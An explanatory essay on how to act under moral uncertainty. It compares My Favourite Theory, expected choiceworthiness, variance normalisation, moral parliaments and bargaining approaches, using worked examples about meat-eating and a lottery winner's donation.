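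Harry should eat the meat under either of the first two rules, but not under MEC, because the meat scores (0.7 × 5) + (0.3 × −100) = −26.5 and the vegetarian dish scores 0.

MEC would recommend the vegetarian dish even if Harry were far less than 30 per cent confident that eating meat is wrong. If *p* is his credence that it is wrong, eating meat scores higher only when 5(1 − *p*) is greater than 100*p*, which requires *p* to be less than 5/105, or about 4.8 per cent. Under MEC, even someone who is 95 per cent sure that eating meat isn't wrong should abstain.

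This result depends heavily on the numbers, which are only illustrations. If the possible wrong were −10 instead of −100, the threshold would rise to a third, and Harry could eat the meat. So the argument depends on the wrong being very serious compared with the pleasure of the meal, and it is not obvious how to compare values from different theories.

When we are unsure about a question of fact, it is often sensible to act on an unlikely possibility. A driver shouldn't speed round a blind corner to save a minute, even if there is probably nobody crossing the road. Sepielli, in *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, imagines a 1 in 1,000 chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity in 20 years. For a million dollars we could build a device to deflect it, but we would have to start now. We should build it, even though we would almost certainly be wasting the money.

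In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord (2018) describe a variation on Harry's case that doesn't need any numbers. Jane would enjoy foie gras and vegetarian risotto equally. She has some credence that animals matter and no reason to prefer the foie gras. The risotto is better if animals matter and just as good if they don't, so it seems plain that she should order it. If so, moral doubts can affect what someone should do, whether or not we accept MEC.

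### How many theories does Harry have?

My Favourite Theory is simple and fits how many people call themselves Kantians or utilitarians and try to live accordingly. It also avoids having to compare values between theories. Edward Gracely defended it in 1996, as did Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman in 2014. They could handle Jane's case by adding that you should consult your second favourite theory when your favourite permits every option.

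Deciding what counts as one theory is harder. Suppose Harry has 40 per cent credence in a theory that permits eating meat, 30 per cent in a utilitarian theory that forbids it because animals suffer, and 30 per cent in a theory that forbids it because animals have rights. My Favourite Theory now recommends the meat, while My Favourite Option recommends the vegetarian dish because Harry thinks it 60 per cent likely that eating meat is wrong. But if he treats the last two theories as versions of a single theory that animals count, that theory becomes his favourite and he should abstain under both rules, even though he is no more confident than before that eating meat is wrong.

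MacAskill and Ord use the same split for Sophie, who is deciding whether to kill one person to save ten. She thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that utilitarianism is true and a 40 per cent chance that a theory forbidding the killing is true. Then she learns that utilitarianism has two slightly different forms, and she gives each a 30 per cent chance. Under both forms, she should kill the one person, but the theory that forbids it is now the one she considers most likely.

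Gustafsson and Torpman proposed counting two theories as one only if you are certain you will never face a choice on which they disagree. This rule settles how to count theories, but it leaves most people with very little credence in any one of them. MacAskill and Ord imagine Tracy, who gives utilitarianism 2 per cent and each of 98 versions of prioritarianism 1 per cent. The versions differ slightly in how much extra weight they give to people who are worse off. All 98 favour an equal distribution of some resources, while utilitarianism favours an unequal one with a slightly larger total. Under My Favourite Theory, Tracy must choose the unequal distribution, although she is 98 per cent sure that it is wrong.

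*Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (Gustafsson 2022) argues that Tracy's case doesn't refute the rule. If Tracy should treat the 98 versions as one theory, there must be a better way to count theories, and supporters of the rule can adopt it. If she should instead choose the equal distribution because it is so likely to be right, she is relying on My Favourite Option or something close to it, which has problems of its own. The first part of this argument depends on someone finding a good way to count theories. Christian Tarsney has suggested grouping theories whose values we can compare, then following the most credible group. But if Tracy couldn't compare any of her theories with the others, she would still have to follow the one she thinks is 2 per cent likely to be right.

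### Going round in circles

My Favourite Option depends on how Harry counts options, though not on how he counts theories. If he counts lentil soup and lentil stew as separate options, theories that favour lentils may disagree about which is better, and each dish is then less likely to be the right choice than a single lentil option would be.

The rule can also lead people in circles. Suppose Harry divides his credence between three theories that rank three meals:

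| Credence | What matters | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Taste | Beef | Chicken | Lentils |
| 30% | The climate, then taste | Chicken | Lentils | Beef |
| 30% | Animal suffering | Lentils | Beef | Chicken |

On the second theory, the emissions from chicken and lentils are too similar to matter. On the third, chicken ranks last because a serving involves more suffering than a serving of beef. If Harry compares the meals two at a time, beef has a 70 per cent chance of being better than chicken, and chicken has a 70 per cent chance of being better than lentils, but lentils have a 60 per cent chance of being better than beef. Like the planner choosing between populations A, A+ and B, Harry could keep paying to change his order and end up with the meal he started with.

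Both rules also leave out how much is at stake. If Harry were 51 per cent sure that eating meat was slightly better and 49 per cent sure that it was an atrocity, both would recommend eating it. Neither rule could ever recommend that Susan split the drug, because she knows that splitting it isn't the best option.

### Why Gustafsson gave up My Favourite Theory

Gustafsson had thought that My Favourite Theory, unlike My Favourite Option, couldn't lead people into a series of choices that was sure to be a mistake. His 2022 paper describes a case in which My Favourite Theory leads them into something similar, and he withdrew his defence of it.

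In the example, you have a credence of 0.5 in each of two theories, T1 and T2. You are about to read a paper that will raise your credence in one of them to, say, 0.6, but you don't know which. Then you will have to choose between a risky act and a safe one. The values of the risky act depend on which theory the paper supports:

| The paper supports | Your choice | Value according to T1 | Value according to T2 |
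|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Risky | 5 | 1 |
| T1 | Safe | 4 | 4 |
| T2 | Risky | 1 | 5 |
| T2 | Safe | 4 | 4 |

Under My Favourite Theory, you will choose the risky act whichever theory the paper supports. If T1 is true, there is a 60 per cent chance that the paper will support T1 and a 40 per cent chance that it will support T2, so the expected value of always taking the risk is (0.6 × 5) + (0.4 × 1) = 3.4. Always playing safe is worth 4. The figures are the same if T2 is true. So you know in advance that playing safe is the better policy, whichever theory is true. This argument doesn't require comparing the values of one theory with those of the other, so a supporter of My Favourite Theory can't dismiss it by denying that such comparisons make sense.

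Your options here depend on what the paper supports, which may seem strange, but Gustafsson has a longer example in which they depend only on chance. Another reply is that you could decide to play safe before reading the paper and stick to that plan, but he objects that you would then be ignoring the moral evidence in the paper. The example also counts against My Favourite Option, because the two rules agree when there are only two theories and two options.

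MEC can't lead to this result if you keep the same exchange rate between the theories' values. Gustafsson thinks any exchange rate would be arbitrary, but concludes that MEC might still be the best rule available. He also mentions that it may be irrational to have credence in more than one moral theory. That wouldn't help Harry, who would still need to know which theory to be certain of.

### The case for MEC

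MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord's more positive argument for MEC is that people should handle moral doubts the same way as factual ones. A diner might be sure that it is wrong to eat a person but unsure whether chickens are persons. The diner may not know whether this doubt is about what chickens can experience or about which experiences make something a person. If the two kinds of doubt needed different rules, the diner might have to find out which kind it was before ordering, which seems absurd when the doubt is equally strong either way.

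People can reasonably be unsure of a basic moral principle even if it is necessarily true or necessarily false, just as they can be unsure of a mathematical claim. The thousandth decimal digit of π is either necessarily a 7 or necessarily not, but someone who hasn't worked it out can reasonably have a credence of 0.1 that it is a 7, and pay up to 10 cents for a bet that wins a dollar if it is. So the objection that a basic moral principle can't have a 30 per cent chance of being true doesn't rule out having a credence of 0.3 in it.

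Another objection is that MEC demands too much. If Dana gives any credence to Singer's argument about famine relief, MEC might require giving away a large part of Dana's salary. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this objection counts the same consideration twice. If Singer's conclusion seems too demanding, that is a reason for Dana to have less credence in it, but not a further reason to reject MEC. This reply is fair, but Dana could think Singer's argument is quite unlikely to be right and still have to give a lot, because the possible wrong is so serious.

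Like the standard theory of choice, MEC also assumes that people should be neutral about risk. MacAskill and colleagues are open to a more cautious rule, as long as it also applies to doubts about facts. Such a rule would make it even harder to justify Harry's eating the meat.

### Is moral uncertainty irrelevant?

Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman think that what Harry ought to do depends on the true moral principles and on his beliefs or evidence about the facts, not on his moral doubts. On their view, he may eat meat despite his doubts if doing so is harmless, but he mustn't if it is gravely wrong, even if he is certain that it is harmless.

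Weatherson argues that good people care about things like their friends and other people's suffering, not about rightness in the abstract. Someone who avoids meat only because it might be wrong, without caring why, seems to have a fetish about morality. Huckleberry Finn helps his friend escape from slavery out of compassion, though he is convinced that helping him is wrong, and many people admire him more than they would if he had followed his conscience.

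MacAskill and colleagues answer that people can care about both. If Harry came to believe that eating animals was wrong, he ought to start caring about the animals, and it is hard to see why he would if he did not care whether his acts were right. They also think we can admire Huckleberry's compassion while recognising that he went against his conscience. Weatherson himself allows that someone might reasonably avoid an act because it might be cowardly or might be free riding. This seems to undermine most of his case, since Harry could equally avoid meat because eating it might be cruel.

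Harman objects that if what people ought to do depended on their moral beliefs, moral ignorance would be an excuse, and a Nazi who was certain of his cause would be blameless. MacAskill and colleagues agree that certainty is no excuse, but think Susan is different because she has considered all the evidence and arguments she can find. Sepielli draws a similar distinction between how confident people are and how well-grounded their confidence is. Harman also argues that people who believe a wrong act is required must care too little about whatever makes it wrong. This may be true of the Nazi, but it is hard to believe of Susan, who splits the drug because either patient might matter.

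A third argument concerns self-interest. Weatherson imagines Bob, who could visit an art gallery on his way home. Bob knows that the art is beautiful and that he won't enjoy it, but he can't quite rule out that seeing beautiful things is good for him anyway. Weatherson thinks Bob makes no mistake by going straight home. MacAskill and colleagues suspect that this seems right only because we assume Bob could do something more enjoyable with the time. They think that if two routes home were equally long and easy, it would make sense for him to choose the one that passed some beautiful buildings.

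Weatherson and Harman are right that in one sense of "ought", Harry's doubts are irrelevant, just as in one sense Jill ought to prescribe whichever drug will cure John. But neither Harry nor Jill can use that advice. Weatherson and Harman's objections also don't favour any of the three rules over the others, because they apply to any rule that takes account of moral doubts.

### Why the argument about meat isn't so simple

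A similar argument seems to apply to abortion. Isobel is twenty weeks pregnant and thinks it unlikely that the fetus has a right to life. If it does, an abortion would be very seriously wrong. Having the baby and letting someone adopt it would be a great burden on her, but she would not risk killing anyone with a right to life. Lockhart thought such reasoning made much of what philosophers write about the morality of abortion unnecessary for practical purposes.

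In *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill (2019) warns that these arguments are too simple, partly because moral issues interact. People who are unsure about animals are usually unsure about other moral questions too, such as population ethics and what they owe to the poor, and these doubts can change whether they should eat meat.

When people buy more beef, farmers raise more cattle, and many cattle seem to have moderately happy lives. According to total utilitarianism, it can be good to create such lives, so it might be wrong *not* to buy beef. Suppose Harry gives this view half of the 0.3 that he had given to the view that eating meat is gravely wrong, and that buying beef is worth 100 if it is true. The expected choiceworthiness of beef is now

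(0.7 × 5) + (0.15 × −100) + (0.15 × 100) = 3.5

This is higher than 0, so the beef is the better choice under MEC. A utilitarian who thinks lives below some critical level make the world worse might disagree, depending on how happy the cattle are.

The argument for avoiding factory-farmed chicken is much stronger, because those birds probably have lives worse than no life at all. MacAskill and colleagues think the argument is basically right on almost any reasonable moral view. Even so, it depends on a judgement about which lives are worth living, and the duty to help the poor complicates it further. In 2016 GiveWell estimated that about $3,200 could do as much good as saving a child's life. A strict vegetarian diet that cost an extra $1.53 a week would cost about that much extra over forty years. Vegetarian food is often cheaper than meat, but a strict vegetarian can never spend less than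 someone who eats whatever is cheapest. Harry therefore has a third option. He can eat the cheapest food, even if it is sometimes meat, and give away what he saves.

Isobel's choice has similar complications. If she has some credence that human life usually contains more bad than good, or that more people would do too much damage to the environment, then having the baby is also morally risky. She might also think that the time and money she would spend on a pregnancy could save other people's lives. But if it is good to create a happy person, she has an additional reason not to have an abortion. To apply MEC, Isobel has to decide how much credence each of these views deserves, which requires the philosophical arguments that Lockhart thought she could do without.

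## A lottery winner's donation and comparing stakes across theories

Under MEC, Harry should avoid the meat because eating it scores −100 if it is gravely wrong and only 5 if it is harmless. Those numbers come from different moral views, and we assumed they belong on the same scale.

An example in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (Makins, 2025) shows how much depends on this assumption. A lottery winner, whom we can call Grace, wants to do the right thing by giving away much of her winnings. She has a credence of 0.4 in an impartial view, on which she should give to whichever charity does the most good, and 0.6 in a family view, on which she has special obligations to her close relatives.

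| | Impartial view (0.4) | Family view (0.6) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria charity | 1,000 | 40 | 424 |
| Family | 10 | 60 | 40 |

The charity's total is much higher. If we multiply both of the family view's numbers by 100, that view still rates helping the family as one and a half times as good as giving to the charity, so nothing in the view seems to have changed. But the charity's total is now (0.4 × 1,000) + (0.6 × 4,000) = 2,800, and the family's is (0.4 × 10) + (0.6 × 6,000) = 3,604, so Grace should help her family. Any multiplier above 33 reverses the original result.

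### Why we can multiply the numbers

Celsius and Fahrenheit are interval scales, which means only the relative sizes of differences matter. The rise from 10°C to 30°C is twice the rise from 10°C to 20°C, and the same is true in Fahrenheit, where the rises are 36 and 18 degrees. The zero point and the size of a degree are conventions.

Many philosophers think choiceworthiness works the same way. Suppose leaving the money in a drawer scores zero on the family view. The scores of 40 and 60 then mean that a sure gift to the charity is exactly as good as a gamble with a two-thirds chance of helping the family and a one-third chance of leaving the money in the drawer, since 2/3 × 60 = 40. The same holds if the scores are 4,000 and 6,000. In general, we can replace every number *x* with *ax* + *b*, where *a* is positive, and still describe the same theory.

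Adding *b* is harmless because it raises both of Grace's totals equally, but multiplying by *a* changes how much one view counts against the other. We can convert Celsius to Fahrenheit because both measure temperature, but neither of Grace's views provides a rate for converting its values into the other's.

Makins distinguishes two reasons for this. The scale problem is that nothing fixes the size of a unit, even when two theories agree about what makes acts choiceworthy, as two slightly different versions of prioritarianism do. The reference problem is that some theories don't measure the same thing. If one is about welfare and another is about rights, there may be no rate for converting between them.

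### Looking for common ground

If two theories share a value, we can use it as a common unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who is sure that welfare matters but unsure whether beauty does too. This person would naturally think that a unit of welfare is worth the same whether or not beauty matters. Harry could defend his numbers in this way if his two views agree about everything except animals.

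Grace's views overlap as well, because both give some value to helping strangers and some to helping relatives. But she could match them at either point:

| What the views agree on | Charity and family, impartial view | Charity and family, family view |
|---|---|---|
| The value of helping strangers | 1,000 and 10 | 1,000 and 1,500 |
| The value of helping relatives | 1,000 and 10 | 6.7 and 10 |

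With her present credences, she should give to the charity whether the views agree about strangers (1,000 against 904) or about relatives (404 against 10). If her credence in the impartial view were only 0.2, she should help her family if the views agree about strangers (1,202 against 1,000), but give to the charity if they agree about relatives (205 against 10).

Stakes can be hard to compare even across very similar theories. MacAskill and colleagues compare a utilitarian, who values a life by its number of years, with a prioritarian, who uses the square root of that number. Extending a life from 16 years to 25 is worth 9 to the utilitarian and 5 − 4 = 1 to the prioritarian, so one prioritarian unit seems to equal 9 utilitarian ones. But extending a life from 64 years to 73 is worth 9 to the utilitarian and only about 0.54 to the prioritarian, so one prioritarian unit seems to equal about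 16.5 utilitarian ones. A utilitarian and a Kantian may have no common measure on which to base a comparison.

### A universal scale

MacAskill and colleagues suggest that choiceworthiness is a real quantity, like mass. Many people think everything in the universe could have been twice as massive, even though every comparison between objects would have been the same. Similarly, two moral theories might rank all acts and gambles identically, even though everything matters twice as much according to one of them.

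Their example is Sophie, who used to think her friends and relatives mattered more than strangers but now thinks everyone matters equally. She might have decided that her relatives matter less than she had thought, or that strangers matter as much as she had always thought her relatives did. She would make the same choices either way, but she would have more reason to feel disappointed in the first case and more reason to feel a new connection with strangers in the second.

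On this account, multiplying the family view's numbers by 100 produces a different theory, and Grace has to divide her credence of 0.6 between the two versions. The charity is the better choice as long as her credence in the larger version is below about 0.19.

It is hard to see how Grace could decide this. Each view has infinitely many versions that all imply the same actions, so no ordinary counterexample can favour one over another. MacAskill and colleagues think her reasons for holding a view can help. For example, someone who became impartial because it is arbitrary which people are their relatives might reasonably raise the value of strangers. Such reasons may rule out absurd versions, but they won't give Grace a figure as exact as 0.19. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a more basic worry, that the numbers may only be a convenient way to represent how a theory ranks gambles.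 If so, there is no quantity on which the versions differ.

### Giving each theory an equal say

Another approach is to rescale the theories so that each one's influence is proportional to its credence. Ted Lockhart proposed treating the gap between the best and worst options as equal on every theory. On each of Grace's views, the better option then scores 1 and the other scores 0, and the family wins by 0.6 to 0.4.

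MacAskill and colleagues object that equal ranges give too much influence to theories that put almost every act into one of two classes. Suppose the householder with a murderer at the door is 99 per cent confident in a form of utilitarianism on which the worst possible outcome is ten billion people living in agony, and 1 per cent confident that lying is absolutely wrong. If we equalise the ranges over all possible acts, a lie is as bad on the absolute view as those ten billion lives are on the utilitarian one. The householder must then tell the truth, even if their credence in the absolute view is only 0.000001 per cent. Total utilitarianism poses a different problem, because it has no best or worst possible outcome and so no range to equalise.

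MacAskill and colleagues instead equalise the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. To do this, we subtract a theory's mean from each of its values and divide by the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. The impartial view's mean is 505 and its standard deviation is 495, so the charity scores 1 and the family −1. The family view's mean is 50 and its standard deviation is 10, so the charity scores −1 and the family 1. The totals are:

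- Charity: (0.4 × 1) + (0.6 × −1) = −0.2
- Family: (0.4 × −1) + (0.6 × 1) = 0.2

Multiplying a view's numbers by 100 no longer matters, because it also multiplies the standard deviation by 100. MacAskill and colleagues argue for using variance over other measures of spread because a theory that rates all options equally good has no influence on a decision, and the standard deviation measures how far a theory is from rating them equally.

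But when there are only two options, every theory that prefers one of them gives scores of 1 and −1. The option with more credence behind it always wins, however much is at stake, and Harry would eat the meat. The results also depend on which other options are available. Suppose Grace could buy a yacht, which is worth 0 on the impartial view and 20 on the family view:

| Grace's options | Charity's total | Family's total |
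|---|---|---|
| Charity or family | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| Charity, family or yacht | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Charity by card, charity by bank transfer, family or yacht | 0.40 | 0.45 |

Adding the yacht, which is the worst option on both views, changes the top-ranked option from the family to the charity. Counting two ways of paying the charity as separate options changes it back to the family.

MacAskill and colleagues add a measure so that the method of payment doesn't affect the result. The measure gives every option a size, and the sizes add up to 1. If the charity, the family and the yacht each have a size of one third, the two ways of paying the charity share its third, and the charity wins as it did before.

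This doesn't stop the yacht from affecting the verdict. To prevent that, Grace would have to standardise each view over all possible options, not just the ones she has. There are infinitely many of these, so she can't calculate an average without a measure that sets how much each kind of act counts. She would have to decide, for example, whether all the possible lies should get more weight in the average than all the possible kept promises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there is no obvious principled way to choose. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer to use only the available options, partly because nobody could work out the scores otherwise, and they accept that an extra option can then change the verdict.

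They also recommend equal variance only for theories that can't be compared, as a fair way to reach a decision and not as a measure of what is at stake. Someone who comes to believe that animals matter should think there is more value in the world than before. If we equalised the variance of their old and new views, they would have to conclude that humans matter less than before.

### Swamping and fanaticism

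If we let stakes differ across theories, a theory that assigns very large stakes can decide the matter even when our credence in it is very small. MacAskill and colleagues discuss Brian Hedden's example of a policy that would increase the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion but halve average happiness. Suppose average happiness starts at 1, and we treat a unit of average happiness as worth the same as a unit of total happiness. The policy then loses half a unit on the average view and gains 6 billion units on the total view. Under MEC, we should adopt it unless we are more than 99.99999999 per cent sure that the average view is right.

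A small chance of disaster can reasonably decide what we do, as in Sepielli's asteroid example. MacAskill and colleagues add that it would be absurd to avoid swamping by playing down the stakes. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere and destroy the planet. It would have been wrong to respond that destroying the planet wouldn't be so bad.

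This is a good answer for Teller's case, but the chances can be much smaller and the stakes less believable. Suppose Grace has a credence of one in a million in a religious view on which giving her money to a particular temple is worth a billion, while the gift is worth nothing on her other views. Its expected choiceworthiness is 1,000, which is higher than the charity's 424. A rule is fanatical if even the tiniest chance can outweigh a guaranteed good, provided the stakes are high enough. MEC is fanatical unless there is a limit to how high the stakes can be.

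If the gift to the temple is infinitely good on the religious view, any credence above zero in that view is enough to favor giving it. Absolute duties create the same difficulty under one way of representing them, which Tarsney adopts: fulfilling a duty has a value of +∞ and violating one has a value of −∞. These infinities mean only that no ordinary benefit can outweigh the duty. Tarsney doesn't suggest that Kantians avoid lying because each lie contains an infinite amount of something bad.

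Now suppose Grace also has a little credence in a rival religion according to which the gift is idolatry and infinitely wrong. The gift's expected choiceworthiness is then +∞ − ∞, which is undefined, so she can't use MEC to decide whether to give. MacAskill and colleagues point out that almost any act might be infinitely right or infinitely wrong on some view that a real person can't quite rule out. Assigning zero credence to all such views would solve the problem, but then no argument or evidence could ever change one's mind about them.

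Choosing a different common unit can sometimes help. Suppose Doug, who is nearly certain of utilitarianism, can save ten lives by telling a lie. If saving a life has the same value under utilitarianism and an absolutist view, the lie is infinitely bad under the absolutist view, and Doug mustn't tell it. If the two views instead agree on how bad a lie is, saving lives has almost no value under the absolutist view, and Doug should lie. MacAskill and colleagues think even a fairly small credence in the second comparison would justify the lie, though they admit the first seems more natural.

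### Ignoring small chances or capping value

Grace could avoid the temple by ignoring any chance smaller than, say, 1 in 10,000. But such a limit is arbitrary, and whether a risk falls below it depends on how she describes the possibilities. She could divide a 1 in 5,000 chance of disaster into four kinds of disaster, each with a chance of 1 in 20,000, and then ignore them all. Small risks also add up. Someone who ignored a 1 in 20,000 risk of death every day for forty years would have about a 52 per cent chance of being killed by it. And if Jane's credence that animals matter were below the limit, she would have no reason to prefer the risotto to the foie gras, even though she would lose nothing by choosing it.

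The other standard solution is to cap how much value there can be. Suppose saving *n* lives is worth 100*n*/(*n* + 1,000), which approaches 100 but never reaches it. Saving 99,000 people is then worth 99. A 50 per cent chance of saving them has an expected value of 49.5, which is higher than the expected value of a 49.5 per cent chance of saving everyone on Earth. Hardly anyone would give up the chance to save so many more people to gain half a percentage point in the probability of success. A cap also makes each life count for less when more people have already been saved, which is hard to justify to the next person who needs help.

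The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an argument that we should sometimes accept the long shot. Suppose there are a million people and two plans. The first plan gives an extra year of life to one person, chosen by lottery. The second has a one in a million chance of giving everyone an extra year and a day, and otherwise does nothing. Each person has better prospects under the second plan, so it seems we should choose it, although it will almost certainly help nobody. But fanatical rules imply that some gambles are better than every one of their possible outcomes, which is also hard to accept.

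MacAskill and colleagues defend MEC mainly by arguing that uncertainty about facts leads to the same difficulties, since people can't rule out that going to church will get them into an infinitely good heaven. Whatever solves the problem for facts will probably solve it for morality too. This is a reasonable defence of treating the two kinds of uncertainty alike, but it doesn't settle whether Grace should give her money to the temple.

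### Asking what Grace would want

Makins traces both swamping and the problem of comparison to the practice of taking numbers directly from moral theories. Grace should instead ask how much she would want each option if a given theory were true. Her answers can reflect how much she cares about morality, her own interests and anything else that matters to her. She then uses these answers in place of the theories' own numbers and otherwise calculates as in MEC. Her answers might look like this:

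| | If the impartial view is true (0.4) | If the family view is true (0.6) | Expected desirability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria charity | 100 | 40 | 64 |
| Family | 60 | 90 | 78 |

All four numbers measure the strength of Grace's desires, so they are already on one scale. If someone rewrites the family view with numbers a hundred times as large, she has no reason to want anything more or less. She can also apply the method to the Ten Commandments, which come with no numbers. Her desire to give to the temple if the religious view is true might be only ten times as strong as her desire to give to the charity if the impartial view is true. With a credence of one in a million in the religious view, that adds just 0.001 to the temple's total.

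The philosopher Richard Bradley doubts that we can compare desires across different suppositions, because a supposition is a standpoint from which we judge options and not part of what we judge. Makins replies that we make such comparisons all the time. For example, most people would want to go to the beach more if it were sunny than if it were raining. This seems right, although it is easier to imagine a sunny day than to imagine that Kant's moral theory is true.

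The method is very permissive. Suppose Grace's brother is certain that the impartial view is true but cares little about morality and would much rather have a yacht. He should buy it, according to Makins's rule. Makins accepts this because the rule concerns instrumental rationality, the choice of effective means to whatever ends one has. We can still criticise the brother morally, but not for being irrational in this sense.

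Makins also accepts that swamping could still occur for people whose desires are extreme enough. If judging an act to be right always produced an overriding desire to do it, as Mackie thought Plato believed, a high-stakes theory could swamp everyone's other reasons. Makins suggests that people who believe this about moral judgement shouldn't find swamping so objectionable. On the weaker view that moral judgements always provide *some* motivation, desires need not grow in proportion to the stakes.

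The method is least helpful to someone who, like Grace, wants to do the right thing for its own sake. To match her desires to what is morally at stake, she has to know how the importance of saving strangers on one view compares with the importance of helping relatives on the other, which is what she couldn't work out before. MacAskill and colleagues make a related objection to Sepielli's proposal to measure moral stakes by how strongly a person would be disposed to blame someone. Learning that a demanding theory was true might depress a person so much that all their dispositions weakened, but the theory's demands would be just as serious. Makins can reply that Grace's desires only have to represent what she wants, not how much is morally at stake. That is enough for a winner who already knows how far she would let each view influence her. Grace hoped to settle that from the moral views themselves,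 so she still needs a way to compare them.

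## A moral parliament that divides a charity budget

Two people who disagree about how to spend shared money usually vote or bargain rather than work out whose values have more at stake. Some philosophers think a person who is unsure about morality, like Grace, can decide in a similar way.

### Delegates in proportion to credence

In *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?* (2009), Nick Bostrom described an idea he was developing with Toby Ord. You imagine a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to your credence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and you do what they decide. If Grace's parliament has 100 members, 40 represent the impartial view and 60 represent the family view.

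Under ordinary majority rule, the 60 family delegates would win every vote and never need to bargain. Bostrom and Ord therefore imagine that the delegates expect a lottery in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. In fact, the option with the most votes always wins.

Suppose Grace has $1 million to give and each side sees no value in the other's favourite. Grace could also fund a clinic in her relatives' home town, which both sides think is 70 per cent as good as their own favourite. If everyone votes for their favourite, the impartial delegates expect a 40 per cent chance of getting what they want and the family delegates expect a 60 per cent chance. Both sides prefer the clinic to those odds, so all 100 delegates vote for it.

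Bargaining also lets a small party win on the issue it cares about most by giving way on others. In Bostrom's example, a person with 90 per cent credence in egoism and 10 per cent in total utilitarianism might give some income to research on preventing human extinction and otherwise live selfishly.

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) applies the idea to Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40 per cent credence in the view that only human welfare counts, 30 per cent in one that also counts vertebrates, 10 per cent in one that counts clams as well, and 20 per cent in a rule against eating pork. She should order the pie under My Favourite Theory and the linguine under My Favourite Option. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would probably settle on the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it.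 They can't prove this, since the example doesn't specify how much each side cares.

Newberry and Ord also point out that the older rules resemble parliaments with unusual procedures. My Favourite Theory gives the largest party absolute power, and under MEC the delegates score every option and the highest total wins. The parliament is therefore a family of methods, and they admit that finding the best one may be about as hard as designing an ideal government.

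### When a theory only ranks options

Some theories rank acts without specifying how much better one is than another. MEC can't use a bare ranking, but voting methods can, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. One of them is the Borda count, which MacAskill applied to moral uncertainty in 2016. With three options, each theory gives 2 points to its favourite, 1 to the next and 0 to the last, and we multiply the points by our credence in the theory. Harry's three meals, which led him in a circle under My Favourite Option, score as follows:

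| | Taste (40%) | Climate, then taste (30%) | Animal suffering (30%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beef | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Chicken | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Lentils | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.9 |

Beef wins with (0.4 × 2) + (0.3 × 0) + (0.3 × 1) = 1.1, so Harry no longer has a reason to keep changing his order. But if the restaurant runs out of chicken, lentils beat beef by 0.6 to 0.4, although nothing about either meal has changed. Every voting method has some defect like this. The Borda count also treats each step in a ranking as equally large, even if one step is a slight loss of flavour and another is an atrocity.

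### Bargaining over the money

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace the voting with a solution to bargaining problems that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. The solution depends on the disagreement point, which is what happens if the bargainers fail to agree. To score an option, we take how much better it is than the disagreement point according to each theory, raise that amount to the power of our credence in that theory, and multiply the results. We then choose the option with the highest score.

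Let *x* be the share of Grace's money that goes to the malaria charity, and suppose again that each view values only one cause. The gift is then worth *x* on the impartial view and 1 − *x* on the family view. If the disagreement point is worth 0 on both, Grace should maximise

*x*^0.4 × (1 − *x*)^0.6

This is highest where its logarithm, 0.4 ln *x* + 0.6 ln(1 − *x*), is highest. Setting the slope to zero gives 0.4/*x* = 0.6/(1 − *x*), so 0.4(1 − *x*) = 0.6*x*, and *x* = 0.4. So Grace gives $400,000 to the charity and $600,000 to her family.

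Under MEC, Grace would maximise 0.4*x* + 0.6(1 − *x*) = 0.6 − 0.2*x*, which is highest when *x* is 0, so her family would get everything. If we doubled the impartial view's values, the total would be 0.6 + 0.2*x*, and the charity would get everything. The graph is a straight line either way, so MEC recommends splitting the money only if each further dollar to a cause does less good than the one before. The Nash solution stays at 40 per cent when we double a view's values, because every product rises by the same factor, so Grace doesn't need to compare the two views. The split also stays the same whether she counts two identical versions of a theory as one or two, a choice that caused a problem for My Favourite Theory.

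Choosing the disagreement point is harder. When people bargain, there is usually a fact about what will happen if the talks fail, but Grace's moral views aren't really negotiating. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several candidates, including the worst available result for each theory and simply doing nothing. The choice can greatly change the split. In the last section, the charity was worth 1,000 on the impartial view and 40 on the family view, and helping the family was worth 10 and 60. If the disagreement point is the worst of these results for each view, the charity again gets 40 per cent. If it is instead leaving the money unspent, which is worth 0 on both views, the product is about 29 if the family gets everything, 118 if the charity gets 40 per cent and 145 if the charity gets everything, so the charity gets it all. The family delegates give way because a gift to the charity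 still achieves two-thirds of what they want, while a gift to the family achieves only 1 per cent of what the impartial delegates want.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, avoid this problem by treating the theories' representatives as traders. Each representative owns a share of the money in proportion to your credence in its theory. If they make no deal (the disagreement point), each spends its own share, so the budget is split proportionally by default. They depart from that split only when a deal benefits them. Plant had outlined a similar approach in *Wheeling and dealing* (2022).

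Suppose a donor finds two views equally plausible: total utilitarianism, which recommends paying for fertility treatment, and anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to create people, which recommends paying for contraception. If a representative of each view spends half the money, the two projects cancel out. But both representatives see some value in malaria nets, so they agree to spend all the money on those.

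The temple that threatened to take all of Grace's money would get only $1 of her million, because her credence in that religion is one in a million. Someone like Dana, with 10 per cent credence in Singer's view, could give away a tenth of their spare money and keep the rest. Kaczmarek and colleagues see this as a good compromise, though Singer might reply that it lets people give too little just because they doubt him. The philanthropists Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who have promised to give away billions of dollars, appear to follow a similar rule.

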